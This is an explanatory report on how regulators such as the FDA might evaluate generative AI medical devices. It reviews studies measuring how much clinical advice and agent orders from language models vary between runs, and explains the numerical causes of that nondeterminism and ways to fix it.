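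Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The paper also doesn't explain which generative tools count as devices, so it doesn't clarify the exemption for decision support that a clinician can check.

### The ten elements of the exam

The FDA calls the exam stage "benchmarking", which means running standard tests on the product without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them according to the product's use and risk.

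| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | Does the tool spot an emergency in time, without sending everyone to hospital? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Does it resist manipulation and avoid drifting into other tasks, without refusing reasonable requests? |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Does it admit uncertainty when evidence is contested or out of date? |
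| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Does it know current guidelines and drug interactions? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis? |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Does it adjust doses for weight and kidney function, and notice implausible values? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Do users understand it, and does it avoid coercive language and automation bias? |
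| Generalizability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Do answers hold up across reruns, rewording, reordering and long conversations? |
| Generalizability | Subgroup performance | Does it work as well across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy? |
| Agents only | Agentic skills | Does it notice when another program fails, and stop for human approval before an irreversible step? |

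Most of these elements have some counterpart in a doctor's training. The one on robustness, reliability and reproducibility mostly doesn't, because human candidates don't answer the same question repeatedly. Including it brings part of the demand for repeatable answers into a scheme modelled on human exams.

The element covers four kinds of change, including repeated runs and paraphrases. Running the same question repeatedly measures repeatability, and would have shown that the apixaban tool sometimes outputs "four weeks". Paraphrasing the question measures one form of reproducibility. For example, it tests whether the junior and senior doctors' different questions about apixaban lead to compatible plans.

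A subtler test is to change the order of the facts, which should not change the advice. One hospital's software might list the woman's kidney results before the report on her sealed ulcer, and another's might list them after it. Testers could only try a sample of the possible orders, because even ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

Testing with long conversations can show whether earlier messages affect later answers. If the doctor spends 20 messages discussing the woman's risk of falling and then asks about apixaban, the system might give that risk more weight than it would in a new session. A test that starts a new session for every question would not detect this.

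An overall exam score can't replace these tests, because it can stay steady while individual answers change, and a board that looked only at the total might license the tool twice without noticing. For example, a tool with an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right would usually score between 72 and 88, but about 32 of its answers would switch between right and wrong from one sitting to the next.

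A committee of outside advisers has also told the FDA that premarket evaluation should describe a generative device's repeatability and reproducibility. It warned that companies may find this information hard to provide when they build on someone else's foundation model.

A company would have to set its pass marks before testing, but it isn't clear how it should derive them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes the FDA for not discussing this, and thinks the question should come before those about risk and testing. The criticism applies especially to reproducibility, because the apixaban tool might pass if a company could decide that 80% agreement between runs was enough.

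### Who grades the answers

These tests produce far more answers than doctors can mark. If a company tests 100 cases in five wordings, each with four input orders, and runs every version ten times, it gets 20,000 answers. A doctor spending two minutes on each would need about 17 working weeks. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale, and lists three options: standard test sets, human evaluation, and evaluation by another model.

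According to Innolitics, the FDA would allow any of these if companies fixed their methods in advance and used marking schemes that experts had validated or that drew on clinical guidelines. The graders, even if they were language models, would also have to be independent of both the product maker and the foundation model company. Presumably, a company that built its tool on an OpenAI model couldn't use another OpenAI model to grade it.

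Innolitics has long argued for grading by language models, and suggests that people could label 1,000 reports and use them to train a model that marks the rest. It also sells help with building such graders. The idea is practical, but the grader's mistakes distort the results most when the product is good. For example, a grader that misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones would give an error rate of 22% for a tool that is wrong 20% of the time. For a tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, it would give 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A language model may also mark the same answer differently on different runs, so somebody would also need to test the grader's repeatability.

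Public exam questions are another problem, because a foundation model may have memorized the answers in training. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether independent organizations could keep test sets that developers can't see.

Many clinical questions have no single correct answer, so the grader also needs something to compare the tool with. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or "a median clinician in practice", and asks whether generalists or specialists should set the standard. That choice could decide whether a tool passes. If junior doctors choose the right date for restarting apixaban 70% of the time and stomach specialists do so 95% of the time, a tool that is right 80% of the time does better than the junior doctors but much worse than the specialists. The specialists seem the better standard here, since a junior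 doctor who is unsure could call one.

### From old records to patients

After the exam comes what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, which is roughly the equivalent of supervised practice. Innolitics describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the tool on real records from past patients, such as people who bled while taking apixaban.
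2. In a shadow deployment, the tool reads the charts of current patients, but the people treating them never see its answers.
3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the tool's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the tool.
5. In a prospective study, the company plans the study in advance and follows patients as their clinicians use the tool, sometimes in a randomized trial.

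A company might not need a prospective study in every case, but easier tests leave something out. In a shadow deployment, nobody can follow the four-week advice, so it can't harm the woman, but the company also doesn't learn whether her doctor would have caught the mistake. According to WSGR, the FDA acknowledges that for some products, the clinician and the tool should be tested together. The agency also asks whether to compare a tool with the care a patient would otherwise get, which in some places might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

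The FDA asks how large these studies should be, and Lenz expects sample size to be the main difficulty. The FDA also asks whether closer monitoring after release could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

Product makers may know little about the foundation models they build on, so the FDA has suggested that foundation model companies could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". Product makers could, with permission, refer to this file in their applications without necessarily seeing its contents. According to Innolitics, the file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, and whether audit logs are available. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates.

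Filing would not mean that the model was approved, and the product maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. The commitment on updates may be the most useful part for hospitals, because an update could suddenly change the advice about apixaban. But the FDA recognizes that foundation model companies have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile. Product makers might create a stronger incentive by refusing to buy models without one.

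### The public comments

More than 500 comments offered competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups want developers to be responsible for how generative AI medical devices perform.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, makes the most detailed objection to the comparison with doctors. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it opposes "broad claims of generalized 'competency'" and wants the FDA instead to assess particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to escalate, and to identify where a system is unreliable.

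The Chamber's objection has merit. A medical exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners can assume that someone who does well on the sample has studied the rest. A language model that answers hard questions about anticoagulants may still make mistakes when the chart is rearranged. Calling a model "competent" could also encourage doctors to use it for untested tasks. However, the FDA already proposes to test each product for its intended use, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. Lenz likewise argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device companies already do.

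The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but says companies couldn't apply them consistently, because the line between informing and directing isn't clear. It asks for worked examples from different areas of medicine. It worries that small differences in how a company describes a product could lead to very different requirements, and that companies would design around the boundaries. It rejects any presumption that a tool is riskier because patients use it, and wants the FDA to look at whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

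### Which language models the FDA has cleared

Sources disagree about whether any generative AI device has passed FDA review. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way. But Innolitics says the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, on 23 December 2025 (K253281). UpDoc went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

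Innolitics gives a date and a file number for the clearance, so its account is probably right. The two reports may also differ in what they count as a generative AI device. Innolitics describes UpDoc as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", with a clinician supervising. By that description, the language model talks to the user while fixed rules determine the treatment, so someone counting generative AI devices could reasonably leave it out.

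Neither source reports that the FDA has cleared a language model to give open-ended treatment advice. UpDoc is also weak evidence that the agency will accept advice that varies between runs, because the part that determines treatment follows a fixed protocol. Clearing a tool that sets the date for restarting apixaban without such a protocol would be a quite different decision.

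## How much the answers vary from run to run

The woman with the ulcer and the tool that changes its advice one time in five are invented, but how often real models change their advice matters to all four views. If only the wording differs between runs, clinicians already have most of what the advocates of repeatable answers want. If the treatment differs, a doctor who checks one answer, or a hospital that logs one, misses other treatments the tool might have recommended.

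Researchers have rerun medical questions on dozens of models. Their main results range from almost no variation between runs to variation in every case, partly because the studies measured different things.

### Measuring the variation

The easiest way to measure variation is to have software score how similar the answers are in meaning, but this can miss a change of treatment. Agreement on the recommended treatment is closer to what matters to a patient. To measure it, someone reads each answer, notes which treatment it recommends, and counts how often the runs match.

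Many studies report the share of cases in which at least one run differed, and this share depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose a tool is asked whether to restart apixaban or wait, and each run has a 10% chance of departing from the tool's usual answer. The chance that five runs all give the usual answer is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a study with five runs per case would find a difference in 41% of cases. A study of the same tool with ten runs per case would find a difference in 65%, because 0.9¹⁰ is 35%.

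Comparing pairs of runs avoids this problem. Two runs disagree if the first departs from the usual answer and the second doesn't (0.1 × 0.9), or the other way round (0.9 × 0.1), so the chance of disagreement is 18% in both studies. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting pairwise disagreement for this reason.

An average rate of variation doesn't show which cases vary. A tool might give the same answer every time on 80% of cases and choose randomly between two equally likely answers on the other 20%. Its runs would differ from the usual answer 10% of the time on average, but only 19% of cases would show a difference within five runs, and 20% within ten. A hospital would want to know which cases are in that 20%.

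Some studies report kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If a model recommends chemotherapy for 90% of patients and surgery for the rest, two unrelated sets of answers would match 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa can be misleading when a model always gives the same answer. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a study of tubes and lines on chest X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of zero for one type of heart catheter because it consistently reported that the catheter was absent.

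None of these measures shows whether the repeated answer is right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patient records, therefore also counts the cases that a model gets right on every run and those it gets right at least once. The two tools described earlier both score 80%, but they differ on these counts. Tool A, which always fails the same 20 cases, gets 80% of cases right on all five runs and the same 80% right at least once. Tool B, which has an 80% chance of getting each case right, gets 33% right on all five runs and almost 100% right at least once.

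### Different words, similar meaning

The wording of answers usually changes from run to run. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, put 100 consumer health questions to four small downloadable models and to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each model answered each question ten times at a low temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 76 to 99% of the answers were unique, even ignoring capitalization and punctuation. But the average similarity of meaning between runs was 0.94 to 0.97, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

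One question was about afibrinogenemia, a rare disorder in which the blood lacks a protein it needs to clot. One model's ten answers were all worded differently but described the disorder in nearly the same way.

The high similarity scores are only weak evidence that the models give the same advice each time because, as Buskila warns, this measure rarely gives low scores. In the same study, every model scored about 0.84 or 0.85 when the software compared its answers with the reference answers, but a grading model gave one of them only 0.45 out of 1 for correctness and safety on the same questions. If partly wrong answers can score 0.85, a score of 0.95 between runs doesn't rule out different advice.

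Models with similar scores for consistency can also behave very differently. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, asked three models to write exercise plans for six invented people, 20 times each, with the temperature set to zero. GPT-4.1's 120 texts were all different, with an average similarity of 0.955. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.950 but produced only 33 different texts, including just two in 20 runs for a patient with knee arthritis and a risk of falling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 different texts and had the lowest similarity, 0.903.

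The plans sometimes differed in substance too. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), an earlier study of Gemini 2.5 Flash, found average similarities of 0.88 to 0.94, but the same patient could still receive plans that differed in structure, such as in exercise intensity. The researchers consider this a possible safety problem. Plans varied most for patients whose condition left a wider range of reasonable options.

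The largest study in this area measured only meaning and word probabilities. Shyr and colleagues collected 912,000 answers by running 608 cases 100 times with each of five prompts on each of three models. The cases were 518 exam questions and 90 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness earlier doctors couldn't identify. The choice of prompt affected repeatability less for these patients than for the exam questions. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorized patterns from the public exam questions but relied on more generic reasoning for patients they had never seen.

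None of the study's four measures counts how often the diagnosis changed. This limits the finding that consistency generally didn't predict accuracy, because a model that keeps changing its diagnosis might still be wrong more often than one that doesn't. All three models tested are now outdated.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) took a similar approach with newer models. The researchers collected 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from online discussions, wrote five versions of each, and ran every version 30 times. The meaning of the answers stayed highly consistent across reruns and across versions. The kind of prompt that made answers less consistent differed between the two models, so a hospital that changes supplier can't assume that a prompt that gave consistent answers before will still do so.

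GPT-5's answers to 13 of the 15 questions scored higher for reproducibility than for repeatability, although changing the prompt ought to add variation. Shyr and colleagues' method averages all the runs for each prompt before comparing the prompts, so differences between individual runs largely cancel out, which may explain the result. For example, if a fifth of the answers to every version of a question were "four weeks", the averages would be almost identical, and the model would get an excellent reproducibility score.

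### When the decision changes

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025), one of the first studies to count decisions, included a patient very like the woman with the ulcer. This patient was 72, took apixaban for atrial fibrillation, and had bled from a stomach or duodenal ulcer. Two days after a specialist sealed the bleeding vessel, she wanted to go home, and the decision was whether she should restart apixaban before leaving.

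The researchers put this question to six models in the spring of 2025, five times each in fresh sessions. Three models usually recommended restarting and three usually recommended waiting:

| Model | Usual answer | Runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Restart | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-o1 | Wait | 3 of 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wait | 5 of 5 |
| Grok 3 | Wait | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Restart | 4 of 5 |
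| OpenEvidence | Restart | 5 of 5 |

The other three dilemmas were whether to give blood to a patient with borderline anaemia, whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test had worsened slightly, and whether to give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure. Across all four dilemmas, 18 of the 120 answers (15%) differed from the same model's majority answer to that dilemma. When two runs of the same model on the same dilemma were compared, 25% of the pairs disagreed. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and dilemma (50%), the runs did not all give the same answer. Any of these three figures could fairly be called the rate of inconsistency.

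OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation in all five runs of every dilemma, but on the ulcer question it was the only model whose answers left out the woman's risk of stroke. Landon and colleagues note that its short, confident answers could hide real uncertainty from a busy doctor. No model's answers mentioned that good doctors disagree on these dilemmas.

The researchers chose dilemmas without a clear right answer and described each one in a few lines, so these rates are probably higher than a doctor would see across ordinary questions. They thought fuller descriptions might reduce the variation. Later studies gave models detailed summaries of real patients, and the answers still varied from run to run.

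*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 107 cases from a Korean hospital's tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on cancer treatment. The patients had cancers of the bile ducts, the pancreas or nearby organs. Each model saw the scan reports, biopsy results and blood tests, and chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests. The researchers gave each model each case four times, in separate sessions. Later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of comparisons for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between.

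These differences were between whole categories of treatment, such as surgery instead of chemotherapy. For 10 of the 107 patients, GPT-5.2 had no single most common answer across its four runs. OpenAI's software routes each question to a faster or slower version of the model without showing the user which, so some of the variation may come from switching between versions.

Rerunning the cases also changed which model ranked first. The models agreed with the tumour board in 48.6 to 72.9% of cases when judged by their first answers, and in 66.3 to 74.5% when judged by their most common answers. The second comparison leaves out tied cases, which makes the models look slightly better. Still, a hospital that chose a product after running each case once might choose the wrong one.

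Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, under tighter conditions, with the relevant guidelines loaded and web access switched off. They asked it about treatment after surgery for 30 patients, on three different days. The model applied German, European and American guidelines separately, making 90 combinations of patient and guideline. All three runs agreed in 61 of them (68%). Some of the differences may have been small, because the researchers looked at details such as the length of treatment as well as the main choice of treatment.

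Agreement between runs was lower for bowel cancer than for pancreatic cancer. After pancreatic surgery, the guidelines recommend chemotherapy for most patients whose cancer hasn't spread. After bowel surgery, the choice depends on several test results, and sometimes either chemotherapy or surveillance is acceptable. The model's majority answers also matched the German guidelines less often for bowel cancer (5 of 10 patients) than for the other two cancers (8 of 10 each). Unstable answers and departures from the guidelines tended to occur together here, though ten patients per cancer is a very small sample.

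Krollmann and colleagues settled each case by majority vote, but they point out that a two-to-one vote discards a reasonable minority opinion that a real tumour board would discuss.

Much of the earlier research on tumour boards can't show how much answers vary from run to run. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies and found that only nine repeated their queries. Only four systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically important ones. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while in another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Both models are old, and the two studies differed in too many ways to show that one company's model was more consistent.

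Answers to patients' everyday questions vary less. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, tested three chatbots twice on 150 questions about breathing problems. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Outright contradictions were rare, occurring on one, three and five questions respectively. However, Grok's advice on how urgently to seek care differed seriously between runs in eight cases, and ChatGPT's in two.

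In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) found similar stability on 60 short ethical dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. Over three runs at a temperature of zero, GPT-5 gave the same answer in 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% and DeepSeek-R1 in 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its answer, though it refused to answer one dilemma. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, also never changed its answer, but it said no to 50 of the 60 proposals, so its consistency may come more from a tendency to say no than from careful judgement.

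Converting these results to pairwise disagreement makes them easier to compare:

| Study | Question | Runs | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | Ethical dilemmas, yes or no | 3 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 10% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | Patients' questions about breathing | 2 | 6% (ChatGPT-5.5) to 15% (Grok 4.1) |
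| Jo and colleagues | Type of cancer treatment | 4 | 13% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 30% (GPT-4o), compared with the first run |
| Krollmann and colleagues | Cancer treatment after surgery | 3 | 21 to 32% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Landon and colleagues | Inpatient dilemmas, two options | 5 | 25% (average of six models) |

The figure for Krollmann and colleagues is a range because it is unknown whether two runs matched or all three differed in the cases where the three didn't all agree.

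The variation clearly affects the decision itself, and it isn't rare for difficult treatment choices. Answers varied less for patients' questions and yes-or-no dilemmas than for cancer treatment, but the studies also used different models, settings and definitions of agreement. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* provides better evidence that the type of question matters, because it tested the same four models on several kinds of question about thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Answers matched between sessions about 93 to 95% of the time when only one option could be right, but 72 to 84% of the time when several could be.

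Doctors also disagree most when there are several reasonable options. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings varied more than the models' did. Some inconsistency may therefore reflect real uncertainty about the best treatment.

### Whether newer models are steadier

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the problem fades as models improve. In the Korean study, GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the least stable. In the chest X-ray study, the kappa for agreement between runs on whether a breathing tube was present and well placed was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers suspect that the companies' default settings, including temperature, explain much of the gap.

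Other comparisons show no improvement. *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* asked models each question about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery three times. A grading model gave GPT-4o full marks for consistency on 80% of questions and GPT-5.2 full marks on 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. With guidelines added to the prompt, both got full marks on about 80%.

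*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* found that GPT-5.1 was the least consistent model tested. Researchers ran each of 54 cases three times and scored each answer out of 15. GPT-5.1's average score was unremarkable, but its scores on the same case typically varied by 2.7 points (one standard deviation), compared with 1.0 to 1.4 for the other models. In one case, its best and worst answers were 11 points apart.

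Some older models gave consistent answers on at least some tasks. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, a study of patients with a narrowed heart valve, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment on all ten runs for a given patient, while smaller models gave varying recommendations. So neither a model's age nor its general ability reliably predicts how consistent its answers will be on a particular task.

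Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested in these studies. The findings of Shyr and colleagues and of Landon and colleagues, and the figures for GPT-4o, are best read as evidence that answers can vary between runs and as examples of how to measure that variation. The results for GPT-5.4 Thinking and ChatGPT-5.5 are much more relevant to tools in use in late 2026, and they show that clinical decisions still varied.

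### When the output is an order

An inconsistent agent can have more direct effects, because it may place an order instead of writing advice. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined this in September 2026 with MedAgentBench, a simulated patient record system built from real patients' de-identified records. An agent receives a task, searches the record, and sends requests to add something to it. A program then marks the attempt as pass or fail. The test's designers run each task only once.

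The researchers used 50 tasks of five types. Two types always require the agent to add something, either a referral or a measurement such as blood pressure. In the other three, the correct action depends on the patient's results. For example, the agent should order magnesium only if the latest level is recent and low. The researchers ran each task five times with each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs.

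To decide whether two runs placed the same order, the team mainly compared where each request went and everything in it. A run that ordered nothing counted as different from a run that ordered something. Comparing everything the agents wrote would have exaggerated the differences, since two runs can search the record in a different sequence and still place the same order, while comparing only whether each run passed would have hidden real differences.

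A stricter measure covers only clinical content: the code for the test or referral, the recorded value, the drug, and the dose and how to give it. It ignores times and descriptive labels, so "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" count as the same if the code matches. If labels had counted, Llama at the low temperature would have had changed content in 10 of 21 tasks instead of none.

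The results cover only tasks in which the agent placed at least one order in five runs:

| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Pairs of runs that disagreed | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Some runs ordered, others didn't | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
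| Pass or fail mark changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

At the higher temperature, Llama never placed identical orders in all five runs of any of these 43 tasks. In 26 of them, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. Some of those orders may have been unnecessary, because in three of the five task types, the right action can be to order nothing. But a missed order would be hard to notice, because in 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent only declared that it had finished.

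The content of the order changed between runs in 28 tasks. The code differed in 23, the recorded value in 18, the drug in 5 and the dose in 3, and some tasks differed in more than one way. In a task to record a blood pressure of 118/77, one run filed "118/77" under the code for the upper reading, another filed 118 under the code for the lower reading, and a third filed 77 there. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the drug, while another entered an observation in the record instead of a prescription. Differences like these come from plain mistakes, whereas two different opinions about when to restart apixaban can both be defensible.

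Other orders went to the wrong address within the record system. The researchers sent identical referrals to the right and wrong addresses on the real server software, which rejected only the one sent to the wrong address. MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders and returns a success message for any readable request, so the agent had no chance to correct the mistake.

Much of this variation does not show up in the pass/fail results. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, all five runs failed even though the orders differed. The same was true of all 10 tasks in which Qwen's orders differed at that temperature. Differences between failed runs matter because a missing referral and a misfiled blood pressure have different consequences for a patient and need different fixes. An engineer who examined only one of the five runs might fix one fault and miss the others.

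Bellibatlu and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from these results. Both models are small, with about 4 billion and 8 billion numerical parameters, and the team compressed them by storing those parameters at low precision to run them on a single consumer graphics card. A hospital that couldn't send records outside might use a similar setup, but leading models are far more capable. These two passed only 18 to 31% of runs. When the team reran Qwen with less compression, orders still differed in all ten tasks where they had differed before, but misdirected orders disappeared and missing orders became more common.

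The agents had to write their requests in a raw technical format, which caused many of the failures. A later version of MedAgentBench removes that step, and GPT-4.1 has passed 91% of its tasks. The low temperature reduced the differences between runs but didn't remove them. At a temperature of zero, the models repeated themselves exactly when the computer handled one request at a time, but some of their wording changed when it handled several at once.

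Neither model changed the clinical content of its orders on any task it passed in all five runs. The study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but not that an agent good enough to pass would place different orders for the same patient.

The closest evidence on a leading model comes from *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched patient records and answered 2,789 questions, five times each. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points out of 100, and its scores on individual questions were also close from run to run. Different answers can still get the same score, for example when two lists of drugs each leave out a different one. The tasks also involved predicting what had happened to past patients, including which drugs and tests their doctors ordered next, so the agent never placed an order itself.

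## Whether a language model can be made to repeat itself

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small models, and each repeated its answers exactly at a temperature of zero as long as the computer handled one request at a time. Commercial services handle many requests together, and a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer there. The preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* calls identical reruns unrealistic, which is still largely true for a hospital that rents a model from a company but no longer true for anyone who controls both the model and the computer it runs on.

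### Why a temperature of zero isn't enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring word instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should produce the same text each time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* by giving five models, all now old, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each. On some sets, accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, and it didn't produce ten identical texts for any of them.

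Atil and colleagues could only guess at why outputs varied, because companies were running most of the models for them. One clue was that Llama-3-8B's output stopped varying when they ran it on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Between 1 and 2, this format can hold only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078).

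- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the total is 1.0078.
- If it starts with 1 and 0.0016, it gets 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 makes 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so the total is 1.

A model performs billions of additions for every word, and their order can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the main cause isn't the unpredictable times at which the parts of a graphics chip finish their work, although many engineers had thought it was. The company multiplied the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

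The order changes because a server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the chip splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The junior doctor's question about apixaban might share a batch with two other requests at three in the morning and with forty at ten. This changes the rounding, though the other users' text doesn't leak into the doctor's answer. The server would return the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, but no user can control what others ask.

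Usually this makes no difference because the leading word is far enough ahead, as in the earlier example where "restart" scored 2 and "hold" scored 1. It matters when two words are almost tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software chose the more probable word each time, so the two texts differed from that word onward.

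Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but that almost nothing matched after the first difference.

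### How much rounding changes the answer

Replacing "know" with "have" does no harm unless it changes the reasoning that follows, and a long answer has more places where that can happen. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers), more than 90% of the answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point, but accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The standard deviation was 9 points on a harder competition exam, but that exam has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points.

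The clinical evidence is limited but fairly reassuring. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three clinical prompts and two models at a temperature of zero, with and without a fixed seed. (A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws, so the same seed should produce the same draws.) They ran each combination 20 times while other requests shared the computer, and 4 of the 12 no longer produced identical text every time. A question about a deteriorating patient produced three different texts, which all recommended the same action but differed on the kind of shock the patient was in. The answers to a prompt that asked only for a laboratory value from a note never varied.

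With random sampling turned back on, the two open-ended prompts produced between 14 and 20 different texts in 20 runs. So a hospital that can set the temperature to zero should do that first. It would remove most of the variation in wording, at least in models like these, and the rest would come mainly from near-ties between possible next words.

It would also make a close decision look settled, until a busy morning on the server tipped the answer the other way.

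### Fixing the order of the additions

To fix the problem, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected calculations so that the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property engineers call batch invariance. With the new versions, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Making a model's answers repeatable by fixing the order in which the chip adds numbers slows the model down. When a chip processes a small batch of requests, it normally splits long sums among parts that would otherwise sit idle, and a fixed order prevents much of this splitting. *CoRun* (2026) found that every operation it measured took longer, with most of the delay in the largest multiplications and in attention, the step that relates each word to the words before it. The whole batch also slows down if even one request in it needs a repeatable answer. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a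 server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

Several teams have since looked for methods that require less computation. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed, then recheck its words in fixed-size blocks. If a recheck gives a different word, the software goes back to the last word that matched and continues from there. Requests that don't have to be repeatable skip the check. More than half of the requests never had to go back.

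*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) leaves the calculations unchanged and keeps the batch shape constant by filling any gaps with padding. Changes in batch shape therefore no longer alter the order in which the chip performs the calculations. The guarantee holds only while the batch size, hardware and software stay the same. *EigenAI* (2026) returns to rewriting the calculations, but tunes them closely to one family of NVIDIA chips.

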